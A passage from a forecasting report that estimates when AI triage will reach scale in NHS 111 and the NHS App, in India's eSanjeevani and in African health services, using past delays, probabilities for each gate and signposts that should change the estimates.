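The forecast did well when judged by share. NHS Digital's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020-21* (2022) reports that 30% of all 111 triages took place online that year. But the pandemic caused most of the increase. The online service had just over two million contacts in 2019, or about 12% of the total if the phone line was still taking the 15 million calls a year it took in 2016/17. NHS Digital's *Coronavirus pandemic prompts a surge in the number of people* (2020) reports that online sessions between June and November rose from 1.0 million in 2019 to 3.6 million in 2020. Only a quarter of the 2020 sessions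 were about coronavirus, so people had started using the website for other problems too.

The forecast overestimated the volume of online triage. Its regional figures add up to 15.6 million online triages in 2020 out of 53 million enquiries, more than three times the number of calls that the same document gives for 2016/17. Computer Weekly's *NHS England wants to use algorithms to handle NHS 111 enquiries* reported the same totals, 16 million online and 37 million by phone. In 2020/21 an average of 19,000 people a day used the online service, or about 6.9 million over the year. NHS Digital's larger count of 12 million completed sessions is also below the forecast.

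The forecast also assumed that each online triage would remove one phone call. But the document's own analysis of the Australian data found only one fewer phone triage for every eight online. At that rate, 15.6 million online triages would have removed about two million calls.

The English result looks weaker still. *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service* (Turner, Knowles and Simpson, 2021) compared monthly calls in 18 areas before and after the website launched. For every 1,000 online contacts, triaged calls rose by 1.3%, with a plausible range of a 0.4% fall to a 2.9% rise. For the phone and online services combined, advice to call an ambulance rose by 6.7% and advice to go to an emergency department by 5.0%. The study had no control group, covered only the first 12 to 18 months, and counted advice rather than visits, so it can't show how much extra work the website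 caused.

The online share has hardly moved since the pandemic. In February 2026 people completed 612,832 online journeys, about 28% of contacts if phone contacts are taken as an average month's answered calls. That estimate is rough, but using phone triages from the same month gives 29%, and NHS England's May figures give 31%. Completed online triages rose from 7.4 million in 2022/23 (NHS England, 2024) to 7.8 million in 2024/25 (NHS England, *111 online 2024/25*, 2025). All of that growth came from urgent repeat prescriptions, which tripled to 1.4 million. Without them, online triage fell by about 8%.

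Anyone scoring a forecast against this series also needs a rule for missing data. NHS England withdrew the June 2026 figures from its *NHS 111 online statistics* (2023) and never published July's, because a system change had permanently lost some records. The count first reported for June, 746,009 assessments, is therefore unreliable.

### Why forecasts of AI itself have been too slow

In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found most of them too slow (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found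 that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, though they were 20 points too low on one test, Cybench.

Todd found that forecasters underestimated how fast people would use AI, as well as what it could do. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

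A worker or a firm can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, but AI triage in a public service needs a health body to accept the evidence, take on the liability, arrange a contract and persuade thousands of practices. This better explains why ChatGPT handles millions of health questions a day while 111 online has stagnated. Forecasters should therefore expect models to improve sooner than most people think and public services to adopt them later than ministers promise.

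### How long comparable changes took

| Change | Start | Scale reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS 111 phone line | 2010 | 15 million calls in 2016/17 | More than six years |
| 111 online | Pilots from January 2017 | 30% of 111 triages in 2020/21 | About four years |
| Babyl in Rwanda | About 2016 | Two million registrations by March 2020 | About four years |
| AI suggestions in eSanjeevani | Spring 2023 | A form used in over 200,000 consultations a day that year | Under a year |
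| Online GP forms open all day in England | 1 October 2025 | 21% more requests than the month before | One month |

Even the start dates are uncertain. NHS England's *NHS 111 Minimum Data Set 2020-21* (2021) says the phone line started in 2010, *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* says 2011, and *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First* says 2014. These dates may refer to different milestones, such as the first pilot and the national service. Counting from 2014 instead of 2010 would cut the time to scale from more than six years to about two.

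Counting digital contacts can overstate how much first contact is digital, because a contact may be no more than a visit to a website. NHS Direct, the predecessor of the 111 phone line, had 4.2 million calls and 10 million digital contacts in 2011/12, so by that count 70% of first contact was already digital. In 2024/25, people started 30.5 million sessions on 111 online and completed a quarter as many triages. If sessions counted as contacts, the online service would already have well over half of 111's total.

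The fast changes in the table happened inside services that people were already using. eSanjeevani's developers changed a form that health officers had to fill in anyway. English practices already had online forms before the October 2025 rule. Government Technology's *Record number of online GP requests in October* reports that requests were 68% higher than a year earlier. Change was slower where people had to be persuaded to try a new route, and uptake of 111 online also depended on the pandemic.

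AI triage in the NHS App could follow either pattern. If NHS England builds it into the forms patients already use, its share of requests could jump within months of the decision. If NHS England offers it as a separate option, that rise is more likely to take about four years.

### How often NHS dates hold

| Target or forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 111 online available across England | December 2017 | Moved to the end of 2018 |
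| Every patient able to reach 111 through an app | 2018 | Available in the NHS App by May 2019, but the app had only 193,000 users that December |
| A fifth of 111 enquiries online | 2019 | About 12% |
| A third of 111 enquiries online | 2020 | 30% in 2020/21, during a pandemic |
| New 111 contract in North East London | August 2026 | Moved to April 2027 at the earliest |

HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reported the first delay. The app promise was one of seven "digital milestones" that the health secretary Jeremy Hunt set for 2018, according to Pulse. Digital Health's *NHS 111 online hits one million triage since 2017 launch* (2019) confirms that patients could use 111 online through the NHS App by May 2019. Only one of the five dates was even nearly met. These cases don't give a reliable rate, since there are few of them and they may well have attracted attention because something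 went wrong. But they suggest that a forecaster should give an NHS digital date no better than an even chance of being met unless there is a specific reason for more confidence.

The NHS can move much faster in an emergency. In July 2020 its digital staff began designing a system to let NHS 111 book patients into emergency departments. They had a pilot running by November, and NHS Digital says the system was rolled out nationally by December. Yet in March 2021 only 144 of the 178 emergency departments were using it. Anyone forecasting AI triage should specify what share of practices or patients counts as national.

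Past delays can be used to roughly correct the April 2028 target. When NHS England set out its plan for 111 online in March 2017, the target was December 2017, nine months away. It later moved the target to the end of 2018, which made the period 21 months. North East London's contract has gone from 22 months to at least 30. In July 2026, NHS England announced the April 2028 deadline for the app, which allowed 21 months. If that period grows in the same proportions, the date would fall between about December 2028 and August 2030.

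Two cases are a weak basis for a correction, and it helps the app that millions of people already use it. But other assessments are not encouraging either. The government has promised that the app will be a "full front door" to the NHS by 2028, but in February Full Fact's *Is the government on track to make the NHS App* found a published list of features without exact delivery dates. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judges the government unlikely to achieve any of its goals for the NHS, because the goals compete with one another.

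### Combining the gates

A service reaches a new level only when the last of its gates has opened and the rollout has finished:

date = latest of (evidence accepted, law permits, route to deploy) + rollout time

Suppose NHS England accepts the safety evidence for Level 2 in September 2027, has a contract that covers the work by December and authorises automatic advice in March 2028. If the rollout then takes nine months, Level 2 reaches everyone in December 2028. A three-month delay to the authorisation would move that date to March 2029, but the same delay to the evidence would not change it, because authorisation would still come last.

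A forecast that picks the most likely date for each gate and then takes the latest of those dates will usually be too early. If each of three unrelated gates has an even chance of opening by March 2028, the chance that all three have opened by then is only one in eight. For an even chance that all three have opened, each would need a chance of about 79%.

The same idea gives the probability of meeting a fixed deadline. One example is the forecast that, by 31 December 2028, every adult in England who uses the NHS App will be able to get a disposition for at least one kind of new symptom from machine-learned AI, with no clinician reviewing it first. The chances below are illustrative, and each assumes that the gates above it have opened.

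| Gate | Chance | Overall chance if this gate were certain |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England accepts the evidence | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| The law permits it and the state covers the risk | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| A contract or platform can deliver it | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| The rollout finishes on time | 0.5 | 0.43 |

Multiplying the four gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.216, or about 22%.

The first number is high because health bodies have accepted thin evidence before. NHS England called its 111 online pilots safe after fewer than 9,000 triages. In a small test, senior clinicians agreed with 59% of the results from the online version of NHS Pathways and 95% of those from a rival, Expert 24. The national service still runs on NHS Pathways. The second number reflects the need for a written authorisation that a minister or official will have to defend. The third is close to one because the app already has a development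 contract. The fourth is based on the record of past dates.

A much better AI model would raise this forecast only slightly. If it raised the chance that NHS England accepts the evidence from 0.8 to 0.9, the overall chance would go from 22% to 24%. Raising the chance of a timely rollout from 0.5 to 0.7 would instead take the overall chance to 30%.

### When one decision opens several gates

Multiplying gives too low an answer if the forecaster judges each gate separately when in fact they tend to open together. A government that badly wants Level 2 will pay for the trials, issue the authorisation and chase the practices that fall behind. One that has lost interest will do none of these. Suppose there is a 40% chance that ministers are strongly committed:

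| Gate | Committed (40%) | Not committed (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence accepted | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Law permits | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Route to deploy | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Rollout on time | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Each gate has the same average chance as before, but the overall chance is 31% instead of 22%. If the gates were linked as tightly as possible, it would be 50%, the chance of the least likely gate. Splitting gates more finely makes the bias worse. If a forecaster replaced the legal gate with four smaller ones (device rules, data protection, indemnity and professional regulation) and gave each a chance of 0.8, multiplying them would cut the legal gate's chance from 0.6 to 0.41, even though there was no new evidence.

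The estimate can also be too high because it leaves things out. None of the four gates covers a supplier's collapse, a court ruling or a death that makes ministers stop the programme. If there is a one-in-five chance that something like this happens, 31% falls to 25%. Past delays suggest a still lower figure, since similar delays might mean the national tool isn't fully available at any level by the end of 2028. A range of 15% to 25% seems reasonable for this forecast.

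### Ranges by system and level

These ranges are judgements based on the kind of reasoning above, and they lean towards the slower pace seen in public services. "AI-only" means no clinician reviewed the disposition before the patient received it.

| Milestone | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: every NHS App user can have AI take their history (Level 1 or above) | 50–65% | 85–92% | Over 95% |
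| England: every NHS App user can get AI-only dispositions for some new symptoms (Level 2) | 15–25% | 40–60% | 75–90% |
| England: AI-only dispositions answer 10% of all requests to GP practices in a month | 2–5% | 15–30% | 55–75% |
| England: AI questions most NHS 111 phone callers about their symptoms (Level 1 or above) | 1–3% | 15–30% | 65–80% |
| England: AI-only dispositions are the default in general practice (Level 3) | Under 2% | 5–10% | 30–50% |
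| India: AI asks the questions in at least half of eSanjeevani consultations (Level 1) | 35–55% | 65–80% | 85–95% |
| India: eSanjeevani gives AI-only dispositions to patients at home (Level 2) | 3–8% | 15–30% | 45–65% |
| Rwanda, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria or South Africa: a national service gives AI-only dispositions for general symptoms for 12 months (Level 2) | 4–10% | 30–45% | 70–85% |

The April 2028 target has perhaps a 25% to 40% chance of being met, if it means that every app user can have AI take their history. NHS England could nominally meet it by offering the tool to everyone while few practices act on what it collects. Whoever judges the forecast should therefore check whether patients at a random sample of practices can actually use the tool.

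The chance of reaching the 10% milestone by April 2028, the date in the earlier sample forecast, is probably no more than 2% if every phone call counts as a request. English practices receive about 31 million calls and 9.9 million online requests a month, so 10% of the total is about 4.1 million. Around a third of online requests are administrative, so AI would have to answer more than three-fifths of the clinical ones without review to reach that number. If only online requests counted, the threshold would drop to 990,000 and the chance would be several times higher.

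Surveys also give different figures for online contact. Henrys, in *More people than ever using internet instead of phone to contact GPs*, reports an official survey in which 43.3% of people had last contacted their practice online and 40.5% by phone, while the 2026 GP Patient Survey found 31% online. A forecast that used the wrong survey could start with a figure for online contact that is off by about 12 percentage points.

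The telephone system planned for the 111 phone line would not start before January 2029 even on its illustrative timetable, so a national change by the end of 2028 is extremely unlikely. A single provider could still act earlier, as North East London did with speech recognition.

India could reach a firm Level 1 sooner than England because one state-owned body controls the form. The main doubt is whether anyone will first test an AI interviewer in 15 languages. Level 2 is much less likely while national guidelines forbid AI from counselling patients, and changing them would bring little benefit because few patients use this route.

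The African row gives a fairly high figure for 2030 because any one of five countries would be enough. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 41%. The row's figure therefore doesn't show how likely any particular country is to succeed, and most would still be without such a service. The words "general symptoms" exclude the messaging services for mothers.

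The ranges for 2035 are wide because AI could change a lot in nine years. By then, it seems unlikely that the models' ability will still limit services. It is much harder to guess whether the public will accept a default without a clinician, so the forecast for Level 3 in England stays around or below an even chance.

### Keeping score

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

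A single result shows very little about a forecaster's skill. The 2017 forecast, for example, got the share nearly right because of a pandemic that nobody at NHS England had predicted. Forecasters should score several milestones and dates together, and write down their reasons as well as their numbers. If NHS England had separately forecast how many phone calls the website would save, the error in that forecast would have been visible within two years.

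### Signs that should change the numbers

| When | Sign | How to respond |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2027 | The app's AI triage reaches three more areas | If it doesn't, cut the chance of meeting the April 2028 target to below 15% |
| By July 2027 | The London trial covers 200,000 patients | Raise Level 1, and raise Level 2 only if NHS England also publishes missed emergencies |
| During 2027 | NHS Online, the planned online hospital, opens through the app | If it is late, move every date for the app back |
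| By September 2027 | NHS England seeks a national supplier of triage software | If it doesn't, and practices aren't buying their own, lower Level 1 |
| In 2027/28 | NHS England starts buying the new 111 phone system | If it doesn't, roughly halve the 2030 figure for phone calls |
| During 2028 | An African health ministry budgets for the full cost of an AI service | Raise the chance that the service lasts |
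| Any time | India's health ministry changes the rule on AI counselling | Roughly double the Level 2 figures for 2028 and 2030 |
| Any time | A patient dies after AI-only advice and ministers suspend the service | Move Level 2 back by at least a year |

Political priorities could change before any of these. Full Fact notes that in July the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a ten-year plan for Britain later in 2026. If that plan or the next update of the app's roadmap drops the April 2028 date, the Level 1 figures should fall at once.

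For Level 2 in England, the most informative sign would be a written authorisation from NHS England. In the simple calculation, making the legal gate certain raises the chance of Level 2 by the end of 2028 from 22% to 36%. If the gates are linked, the authorisation also suggests that ministers are committed, so the chance of their commitment rises from 40% to 60% and the overall chance of Level 2 rises from 31% to 51%. An authorisation issued in late 2028 would raise the chance much less, because too little time would be left for the rollout.
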